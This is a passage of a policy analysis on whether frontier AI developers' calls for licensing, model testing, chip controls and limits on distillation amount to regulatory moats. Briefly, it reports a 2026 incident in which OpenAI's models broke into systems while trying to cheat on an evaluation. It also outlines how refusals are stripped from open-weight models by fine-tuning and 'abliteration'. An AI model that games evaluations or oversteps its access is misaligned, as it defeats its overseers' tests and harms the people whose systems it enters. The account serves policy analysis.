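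It also leads to a different remedy. Von Thun wants governments to act on safety without allowing the companies to "form a safety cartel", whereas the sensible response to a manufactured crisis would be to ignore it. He pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, and he wants competition rules to stop AI companies from locking in their customers. He also opposes closing the market to Chinese models.

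## Which licensing or approval schemes have the developers asked for?

When Casado and Ng attacked licensing in 2023, some developers had in fact asked for it. In May of that year OpenAI and Microsoft both urged the US government to set up a licensing regime, in which a developer needs official permission to train or release a model. Anthropic asked for compulsory safety tests, while Google opposed a single AI regulator. The scope of each request matters, because a licence that covers only OpenAI and two or three comparable developers affects competition very differently from one that covers every start-up. The stated reasons also matter, and in 2023 they often concerned something other than weapons.

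### Altman in the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing AI models above a certain level of capability. When a senator asked the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing. He also called for independent audits, and for tests that a model must pass before release.

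Altman's written request, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was milder, asking for "licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold. Registration only requires a developer to tell the government what it is building, whereas licensing makes it wait for an answer, and a young company may run out of money while it waits.

Weapons played a small part in Altman's case for licensing. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to name capabilities that should require a licence, he offered two off the cuff: manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents. His example of a dangerous-capability test was whether a model can copy itself and escape. He told another senator that existing models did not need a licensing agency, but he thought one would be needed with progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that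 roughly matches people across most kinds of work. In his written testimony, he mentioned weapons only when describing how outside experts had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

Altman also wanted lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, though he thought they should still face some requirements because a smaller model can also do great harm. He said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and he warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Such a burden would be a regulatory moat, and he gave this warning five months before Ng and LeCun accused his industry of seeking one.

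Senator Cory Booker asked Sam Altman whether he worried about a few companies controlling the technology. Altman expected only a small number of companies to make the most capable models. He saw danger in that but also a benefit, because a government can watch a few firms more closely than many. A regulator who took this view would have a reason to keep the number small, which is what the critics fear. Altman added that consumers need a choice.

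The other two witnesses fit the critique less neatly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the AI industry's claims, had no chatbot to sell. He explicitly warned of regulatory capture, with rules so burdensome that only the big players could meet them. Yet he asked for a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's for drugs, and for an agency that could recall products. He also told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. Christina Montgomery, chief privacy officer of IBM, a very large incumbent, argued against approval before release and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead of rules for the technology.

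### An atomic agency for superintelligence

Six days later, Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders went further in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and limit how widely developers deployed their systems. They justified the proposal by existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and wanted the agency to focus on that. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

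The post also suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast the most capable systems improve each year. The accusers have mostly overlooked this idea. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The limit would stop competitors from leaping past the leaders but give them more time to catch up.

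Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published its own blueprint, *Governing AI*, that same week. It asked for a new agency to license the most capable models and the data centres where companies run them. Microsoft owns one of the world's largest networks of data centres, so it could spread the cost of such a licence over much more business than a small cloud company could. Google disagreed with both companies. In comments to the US Commerce Department in June 2023, it argued against creating a "Department of AI" and preferred that existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets measurement standards.

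### Amodei and biological weapons

Of the developers' requests, Anthropic's relied most on the risk from weapons. In July 2023, Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee about a six-month study with biosecurity experts (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). The study examined whether AI could supply the difficult steps in causing biological harm that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. Existing systems could supply some of them, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that within two or three years AI might well supply all of them unless developers added safeguards, and that many more people could then attempt a large-scale attack.

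He described these findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing on the rest. Publishing a list of the steps that AI had got right would have been reckless, but withholding it meant the public had to take his word. His forecast did have a date, roughly mid-2025 to mid-2026, so later tests can count for or against it.

Amodei asked for tighter control of chips and trained models, compulsory testing, and funding for the science of testing. New models would have to pass safety tests during development and again before release, with priority given to misuse in biology and other national security risks. He suggested that NIST oversee the process. He never called it a licence, but it amounts to an approval requirement, because developers could not release a model until it passed a government-mandated test.

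Amodei was less clear about which models the tests would cover. He introduced them as a regime for "new and more powerful models", then suggested that a law could go beyond voluntary promises by "mandating these tests for all models". He may have meant the powerful models of every company, including those that had promised nothing, but read literally, the phrase covers even a student's project. He stated no exemption for small developers, whereas Altman had repeatedly asked for one. He also accepted that strict standards might slow the whole industry substantially, and that this might be necessary. Anthropic would have had to slow down too, which counts against the view that he was only trying to delay competitors.

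### Company staff on the risk of capture

The fullest case for licensing in 2023 was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by academics, think-tank researchers and company employees. Seven of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper carries a disclaimer that its authors and their employers need not endorse everything in it, so it is evidence of what some company staff were considering, not of what the companies requested.

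Anderljung and colleagues described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, with the developer showing that a finished model meets safety standards before offering it widely. A development licence would apply earlier, because someone could steal a model before release, or the company could use it internally. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate, and that it might well be excessive for the models of 2023. They judged danger by marginal risk, as defenders of open models do.

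They suggested 10²⁶ FLOP, or arithmetic operations during training, as one simple threshold. A developer knows in advance how much computing it will use, and anyone who can afford that much can probably afford the paperwork. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Amodei told the Senate that training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold three years later with an eighth of the computing and need no licence.

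As computing gets cheaper and developers buy more of it, the threshold also starts to cover firms it was meant to exempt. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warned that such thresholds would eventually cover smaller companies unable to comply. Amodei said that the number of chips used to train a model was increasing by a factor of two to five each year, and that chips doubled in speed every one to two years. Together, these figures imply that training computing grows roughly 2.8 to 10 times a year. A company at a tenth of the threshold that kept up with this growth would cross it in one to just over two years. A company that grew more slowly would stay exempt for longer but fall behind those that kept up.

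Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the critics' objection, listing regulatory capture and the centralisation of power among the risks of their own proposal. Regulators would depend on the companies' expertise, which could bias the rules towards industry, and licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences. The paper suggested waiting periods before former regulators could work for the firms they had supervised, independent experts, powers against abuse of market dominance, and subsidies for small developers' compliance costs. Most of these ideas take up a sentence or less. A legislature could easily adopt licensing without these protections, and the companies that employed some of the authors would gain from the omission.

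| 2023 proposal | Which models | Small and open developers | Could an authority stop a release? | Main danger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate testimony | Above a capability threshold | Lighter rules | Yes, in his oral version | Powerful future AI |
| OpenAI, superintelligence post | Above a capability or computing threshold | Exempt below it | Yes | Existential risk |
| Amodei, Senate testimony | "More powerful" or "all" | No exemption stated | Yes, after a failed test | Biological weapons |
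| Anderljung and colleagues | Possibly above 10²⁶ FLOP | Low burdens and subsidies | Yes, if governments chose licensing | Weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, loss of control |

### From licences to voluntary promises

Congress passed none of these schemes, but companies made voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed a set at the White House a few days before Amodei's testimony, and sixteen companies signed a broader set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Such commitments do little to shield the signatories from competition, because a rival can avoid the obligations by not signing.

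Altman reversed himself in May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that government approval of models before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). Fortune (2025) quoted him as wanting sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described all four company witnesses as urging a hands-off approach, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose company had asked for licences two years earlier.

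The reversal is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier reasoning. In 2023 he linked the need for licences to the approach of AGI. In his 2025 written testimony, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office. By his 2023 argument, that strengthened the case for a licence, but he no longer argued for one. He offered the company's own red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as an answer to the new risks.

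Altman's change of position is evidence against the view that safety fears alone drove his requests, but it doesn't fit the moat theory well either. By May 2025, after DeepSeek's success that January, cheap open-weight models were a much greater threat to OpenAI, so a company that wanted licences to shut out competitors had more reason to ask for them than before. The simplest explanation may be political. A Republican administration that wanted to beat China had replaced a Democratic one that was worried about safety, and Altman told each set of senators something close to what it wanted to hear. Anthropic did not move as far. It backed SB 53 in 2025, although that law does not require developers to get approval.

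### The three proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026 developers were again proposing approval before release. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman each published a plan within about five weeks, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three that July. All three plans cited cyberattacks and biological weapons, and called for outside testing of frontier models before public release and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. Altman had mentioned biological agents only in passing in 2023, and OpenAI's post on superintelligence had not mentioned them as a danger of AI. Anthropic was the main developer making the weapons argument in 2023, which critics now treat as the industry's standard pretext.

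Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The agency would have the power to block a model's release from the day the agency opened. Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Review would be voluntary at first, but the body's approval could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman again used the IAEA as his example, proposing a forum led by the United States that would certify both companies and countries.

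| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A federal agency | A standards body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| Who pays? | Presumably the government, perhaps through fees | The industry | Presumably member governments |
| Who could be refused? | Any developer of a covered model | At first nobody, later any developer that fails review | Companies and countries |
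| What does refusal cost? | The release | Possibly access to the market | Access to frontier models and to markets |

Axios reported who would pay for only one of the proposed bodies, Hassabis's, so the entries for Amodei and Altman are inferences from the kind of institution each proposed.

The FAA differs from the agency in Stigler's airline example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided whether the country needed another airline. The FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe, and it is not supposed to refuse a safe one because other manufacturers already make enough. If an AI agency could refuse a model only for failing a published test, a newcomer with a safe model would be approved. A vague standard such as "the public interest" would give the agency room to turn newcomers away as the Board did. Even a clear standard can keep firms out through expense, since certifying a new airliner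 takes years and a great deal of money.

Hassabis's body would be less burdensome at first, because using it would be voluntary. Its weakness is that large companies would presumably pay most of the bill and supply most of the experts, so they could help write the tests before those tests became compulsory. Start-ups founded later would then have to pass them. Federal oversight might prevent the worst of this, but only if the overseers knew enough to challenge the companies, a difficulty that Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out.

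Ball, a policy scholar, had suggested a way round this in 2025. The government would authorise several private certifiers, and developers could choose among them or ignore them all. Those that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer refused by one certifier could go to another, which makes it harder for incumbents to use a single approval body to keep newcomers out. Certifiers might also compete for developers by being lenient, and Ball included safeguards against that. The legal protection could give an advantage to the firms that could most easily get certified, since uncertified rivals would still face the lawsuits.

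Altman's forum would have the most power to exclude other developers, because it would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. If it refused to certify a Chinese company that sells cheaply in Europe, and European governments enforced the decision, OpenAI would lose a competitor through a rule it had helped to design. The forum could also put pressure on a careless developer that no single country can reach. Altman also asked for licensing across borders in 2023, but his superintelligence plan then explicitly exempted open-source projects below the threshold. Axios reported that the 2026 plans also aim at a small class of frontier models, but expected start-ups and open-source developers to find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would.

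The timing has an innocent explanation as well as a cynical one. Washington had already restricted or delayed frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with no settled procedure. A company that expects the government to interfere anyway will prefer an agency with rules and deadlines to a surprise order from the White House. That motive is commercial, but a firm could want predictability without caring what happened to its rivals.

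### How well the requests fit the accusation

LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis together in October 2023, but they had not asked for the same thing. The charge partly fits Altman's testimony, in which he asked Congress for a licensing scheme but also asked it to leave small and open developers mostly alone. His scheme could still have covered a serious challenger to OpenAI, most obviously Meta. The case against Hassabis was weak at the time. Two Google DeepMind employees had helped write the paper on licensing, but Google had opposed a central regulator.

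Amodei's 2023 proposal comes closest to the critics' description. He justified it by the weapons risk, wanted a compulsory test that could stop a release, and offered small developers no exemption. But he proposed a measurement agency as the overseer and volunteered that his own industry might have to slow down. Microsoft's data-centre licence also deserves more suspicion than it has received, because it would have regulated a business in which Microsoft was already one of the largest firms.

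The developers' requests in 2025 contradict the regulatory-moat accusation. OpenAI's chief executive called licences disastrous that year, so it is wrong to say that the company has been campaigning for them since 2023.

The three 2026 plans fit the critique better than anything since 2023, because each combines the weapons warning with a body that could eventually keep a model off the market. Whether they would produce a moat depends on the coverage threshold, the price of a review, how long a decision takes, and whether a refused developer can appeal. A comparison with the FAA or the IAEA cannot settle these details. For a company that publishes its weights, the effect also depends on whether reviewers would demand controls that only a closed developer can provide.

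## What have the developers sought on open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the cheapest competitors frontier developers face, and Ng and LeCun suspect those developers of wanting to outlaw them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly asked for a general ban on releasing weights. They have asked for mandatory safety tests of the most capable models, tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, and action against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. These measures would affect open competitors in very different ways, though critics often treat the requests as one campaign against open models.

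### The case against releasing weights

The safety argument is that a developer cannot recall, repair or monitor a model after releasing its weights, and that users can easily remove the safeguards. A model learns to refuse in a late stage of training that leaves most of its knowledge intact, so a user can train the refusals away and keep the knowledge. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (*BadLlama*, 2023) did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

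Another method, abliteration, finds the internal signal that accompanies refusals and deletes it from the weights. Tom's Hardware reported that many models altered this way are available on Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told the publication that abliteration removes refusals without making a model more capable. A model that couldn't give correct instructions for growing a pathogen before still can't afterwards, though it may now give false ones. The danger of releasing weights therefore depends on the model's capabilities, and is close to nil for a weak model.

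In 2024, OpenAI told the US Commerce Department that it had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off hackers linked to foreign governments who were using its models. If the weights had been public, OpenAI argued, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines unnoticed. The example shows that monitoring works, but not that it prevented much harm, because OpenAI had also reported that its models gave such hackers little beyond what existing tools offered.

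### The case for releasing them

Supporters of open weights reply that closed models are dangerous too. In July 2026, more than 200 companies signed a letter making this case, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published on its website. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

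The argument about outside study is sound. A researcher who can see only a closed model's answers cannot retrain it or examine its internals. Gade and colleagues needed the weights Meta had published to show how weak Llama 2's safeguards were.

The July 2026 break-in, which OpenAI's models carried out while trying to cheat on an evaluation, is a good example for the argument about defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face instead used open models that it could run itself. A filter may have trouble telling the record of an attack from a request to carry one out. Closed developers could give trusted defenders a version with looser filters, but they would have to vet those defenders before an emergency. Axios presented the break-in as a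 live test of Amodei's worries about open weights, which is odd, since a closed developer's models carried it out.

Amodei disputes that openness generally favours the defender. He thinks defenders may be much worse off in biology than in software, because a capable model might help somebody quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years even when things go well. The letter's signatories did not answer this, and the letter discusses cyberattacks but not biology. Their case is therefore strongest for hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw.

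Amodei told the investor Gavin Baker on X that open weights somewhat reduce the concentration of power but mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips. He is right that a very large model is useless to someone who can't afford to run it. But customers don't need to own the machines, since cloud companies can host the model and compete on price.

### From the LLaMA leak to OpenAI's own release

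In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. That June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. They pointed out that LLaMA had written a note pretending to be somebody's son in need of money, while ChatGPT, OpenAI's closed chatbot, had refused. The senators worried about fraud, spam and malware rather than weapons. The comparison favored OpenAI, but nothing in the letter indicates that OpenAI had asked for it.

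A month later, Amodei told the subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that the release of ever more powerful open models was heading down a "very dangerous path". This is the clearest early sign that he opposed open release of frontier models, though he did not propose a ban. The remark circulated again in June 2026 and drew accusations that Anthropic was protecting itself from competition, according to Noqta's *Amodei's Open-Source AI Warning Resurfaces, Igniting an 'Incumbent Moat' Backlash* (2026).

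President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to examine models with widely available weights, and the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked for comments early in 2024. Meta defended open release. OpenAI wrote that open weights and closed services both had benefits, and that developers should take more care over releases as models became more capable of serious harm.

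In its July 2024 report, the NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and prepare to act. If the closed developers hoped for restrictions, they did not get them, even though the administration took their warnings seriously.

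OpenAI came closest to seeking a ban in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors. In a submission to the White House, it called DeepSeek state-subsidized and state-controlled, and proposed that the United States and allied countries ban Chinese equipment and models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. The news site TechCrunch reported this as a call to ban Chinese models. OpenAI replied that it did not want to restrict people's use of DeepSeek, but wanted countries buying American chips to keep risky Chinese technology out of their data centres.

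Even as OpenAI interpreted it, the proposal would have kept a cheap competitor out of many foreign data centres. The privacy argument applies much better to DeepSeek's phone app, which sends what users type to a Chinese company, than to downloaded weights, which anyone can run on a machine that sends nothing to China.

Anthropic's submission to the same inquiry came closer to the weapons argument, reporting that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and for the government to build up its ability to test foreign and domestic models, but it did not ask for a ban.

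The Trump administration, by contrast, encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, partly because they could spread American technology abroad. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its model's weights.

Two weeks later OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had said that January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Before the release, OpenAI's staff retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They reported that it still fell short of the level at which the company's rules require stronger safeguards, and that it trailed OpenAI's closed o3 model. The release counts against the idea that OpenAI wants open weights outlawed. But it cost OpenAI little commercially, because the free model was weaker than those it charged for.

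### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. American officials were already looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Americans would then have needed a government licence to get those developers' technology. Officials also considered issuing security warnings and limiting government purchases.

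That month OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The headline is stronger than the article's evidence. Axios quoted neither company asking for a ban, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models and managing risks, but it had not explained how the framework would treat open weights, which is what an open competitor most needs to know.

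The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July. Accounts differ on whether Nvidia or Microsoft organised it. Nvidia's published version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft's later copy also lists Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, but not Anthropic.

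The signatures are weak evidence of what each company believes. Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position; Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run models. A company that wanted restrictions later could also have signed, since the letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

On 27 July, Amodei wrote in a post on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

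Amodei argued that banning Chinese models would not address the dangers that worried him. His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do with a secret model that no American firm used. His secondary worry was misuse by terrorists or criminals, and he thought open weights could increase that risk. But these people were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not stop them. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and wrote that this "has never been my goal".

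The argument is good, and it goes against his commercial interest on the only measure officials were considering. But it doesn't cover every kind of ban. A ban on publishing dangerous weights anywhere would address the misuse risk if governments could enforce it, and he proposed instead a test that could stop such a release.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, was unpersuaded. Two days later, he wrote in a headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good" (Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The real AI doomsday scenario?*, claimed that Amodei's approach would put open-source models in "software jail". Whether they are right depends on how Amodei's three requests (tests, chip controls and limits on distillation) would affect open-weight developers.

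| Request | Who has made it | Chinese open-weight developers | Other open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on open release | No frontier developer, as a general ban; OpenAI proposed excluding some Chinese models in 2025 | Would lose customers, though copies would survive | Would lose their whole approach |
| Same tests for open and closed models | Anthropic; OpenAI is open to compulsory tests | Little effect unless China takes part | Might fail tests that closed rivals pass |
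| Chip controls on China | Anthropic; reportedly OpenAI | Harder to train strong models | Little harm, some benefit |
| Action against distillation | Anthropic, OpenAI | Would lose a shortcut | Depends on how broad the rule is |

### The same test, with different results

Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to face compulsory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He told Baker that testing frontier models more strictly helps challengers, because the leaders carry the heavier burden. That is true for a small developer well behind the frontier, but an open-weight developer that has nearly caught up would face the same tests, and this is the developer that threatens Anthropic's prices.

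A rule that applies the same safety test to open and closed models can still favour closed developers. Suppose two models contain the same knowledge about making a pathogen. The closed one may pass because its filters catch dangerous requests. An accurate test has to judge the open one without its refusals, because users can remove them, so it may fail. The closed developer gains an advantage because its model is harder to misuse. Whether that is fair depends on how likely the tested knowledge is to help someone do harm.

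An open-weight developer might pass by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data, with little loss of its other abilities. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied with a question, so the method reduces the risk without removing it. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming.

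Two parts of Amodei's wider plan are hard to reconcile with open weights. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a dangerous release. Nobody can reverse an open release, so officials would have to decide beforehand and would have reason to refuse in doubtful cases. He also wanted developers of advanced models to protect their weights with strong security. A legal duty to do so would forbid publishing the weights unless the law exempted models that had passed their tests.

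Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours strict rules for frontier AI, argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can let everybody publish any model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks. Advocates of open weights therefore have to show either that the risk is small or that something other than control over release would contain it. A test, meanwhile, works only if foreign developers take it too. Amodei accepted that China would have to join, and hoped that fear of AI-made biological weapons would persuade it. Without China, an American test would delay Meta or Nvidia while untested Chinese models remained available to download. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the voluntary federal review of August 2026 exempted open models made by American companies, which made it more lenient toward open models than Amodei had asked.

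### Chips

Chip controls make no distinction between open and closed models. Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and OpenAI now supports a similar push in Congress, according to Tom's Hardware. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) also asked lawmakers to cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Remote access lets Chinese developers rent the chips they are not allowed to buy. The Trump administration had been working on its own rule against it since the summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

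Such controls could protect closed developers without mentioning open weights. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. If their successors fall further behind, American closed developers will face weaker competition. Open-weight developers such as Meta and the French company Mistral would gain too, since they could still buy chips. Controls on training also don't make existing models more expensive, because an American host can run the published weights on American machines.

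The safety case for chip controls is mostly about power between states. Amodei describes them as the most direct answer to an authoritarian government with superior AI, and says they help only indirectly against terrorists and criminals. Chip controls might harm the cheapest open models more than anything else the developers have requested, but the case for them therefore depends rather little on the warning about weapons, which critics regard as the pretext. They have one advantage over rules on release, which is that they apply where a government still has some control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

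### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This costs far less than training a model to the same level from scratch. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, which is uncontroversial.

In January 2025 OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also argued that a copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The complaint reached the government, and in April Michael Kratsios, the White House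 science adviser, accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale".

The frontier developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. That history doesn't make fraudulent accounts acceptable, but it weakens the developers' case for a general principle that nobody may learn from someone else's output without permission.

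How much distillation matters is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. The difference of about seven months comes from published ideas, reused training materials and stolen secrets as well as distillation. Stopping distillation alone would therefore set Chinese models back by less than that, and the delay may not matter much to a business that chose a Chinese model because it was cheap and good enough.

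A broad rule could do more damage in the United States. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid all customers, American or Chinese, from using a model's answers to build a competing model. If a law treated breaches of those terms as theft, the largest developers could use it against anyone who had learned from their products. Axios reported fears that such a rule could also restrict independently built open models, presumably because it is hard to prove where a model learned something. In July 2026 both sides said they wanted something narrower. The letter's signatories asked for targeted measures against unlawful extraction, and Amodei said he supported the same thing, but they did not settle how much copying counts as industrial.

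Anthropic can also protect its models from copying without any new rule. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by October the company had begun blocking users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that can help extract a model's reasoning. The block makes copying harder for competitors, but it is an ordinary commercial precaution and creates no regulatory moat.

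Washington had done little by then. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies that engaged in distillation, but by mid-October the government had not put any of them on the Entity List for it. In November officials were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by Hindustan Times. Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen model, would have to disclose this on its website. The rule would not apply directly to open-weight developers, but Chinese developers could lose some customers that don't want to make the disclosure.

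## How did the developers lobby on bills that would bind them?

Frontier developers can answer the regulatory-moat critique by pointing out that they have spent years fighting AI bills, which a company that wanted strict regulation would be unlikely to do. Their opposition refutes the strong form of the critique, which holds that these firms want strict rules in general because any heavy rule keeps newcomers out. It is consistent with the selective form, which holds that they back the rules their rivals would find harder to meet and fight the rest. A firm with the selective motive would oppose many bills but support one when it already did most of what the bill required and a serious rival did not.

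### The EU's AI Act

OpenAI began lobbying on the European Union's AI Act before it had released ChatGPT. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, it argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The Act imposes much heavier duties for high-risk systems. TIME obtained the paper from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and reported on it in June 2023. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

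TIME did not show that OpenAI's paper changed the text of the Act, and Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing. But TIME's report came out five weeks after Altman had asked the US Senate to require licences, and Wei and colleagues cite it to support their remark that many companies favour regulation much less in private than in public. The paper was eight months older than the testimony, so Altman could have changed his mind, but he didn't sound as if he had when he told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

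OpenAI's request in Brussels was ordinary lobbying for a lighter rule and fits neither form of the critique. It would have reduced the duties of every company that makes general-purpose models, so it would have given OpenAI no advantage over Google.

Mistral, the French open-weight developer, came closer to the selective form. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues separately mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Another expert described industry attempts to widen the Act's open-source exemption and raise the computing threshold for advanced models. Critics of regulatory moats rarely count exemptions as moats, although an exemption gives an open-weight developer an advantage over rivals that must pay to comply, much as a fixed compliance cost favors an incumbent.

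The developers split in July 2025 over the EU's voluntary code of practice, which offers makers of general-purpose models one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond what the Act required.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and answer for it in court. The bill did not require a licence, but no American legislature had come closer to the kind of duties Altman described to the Senate. OpenAI opposed it, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should legislate instead because the issue affected national security. Wiener replied that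 Kwon had not criticised any of the bill's provisions.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener objections. Meta's were mostly about open weights. It argued that developers would hesitate to publish a model if they could be liable for what strangers did with it. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hardest, with Casado among its public voices, and start-up founders joined in.

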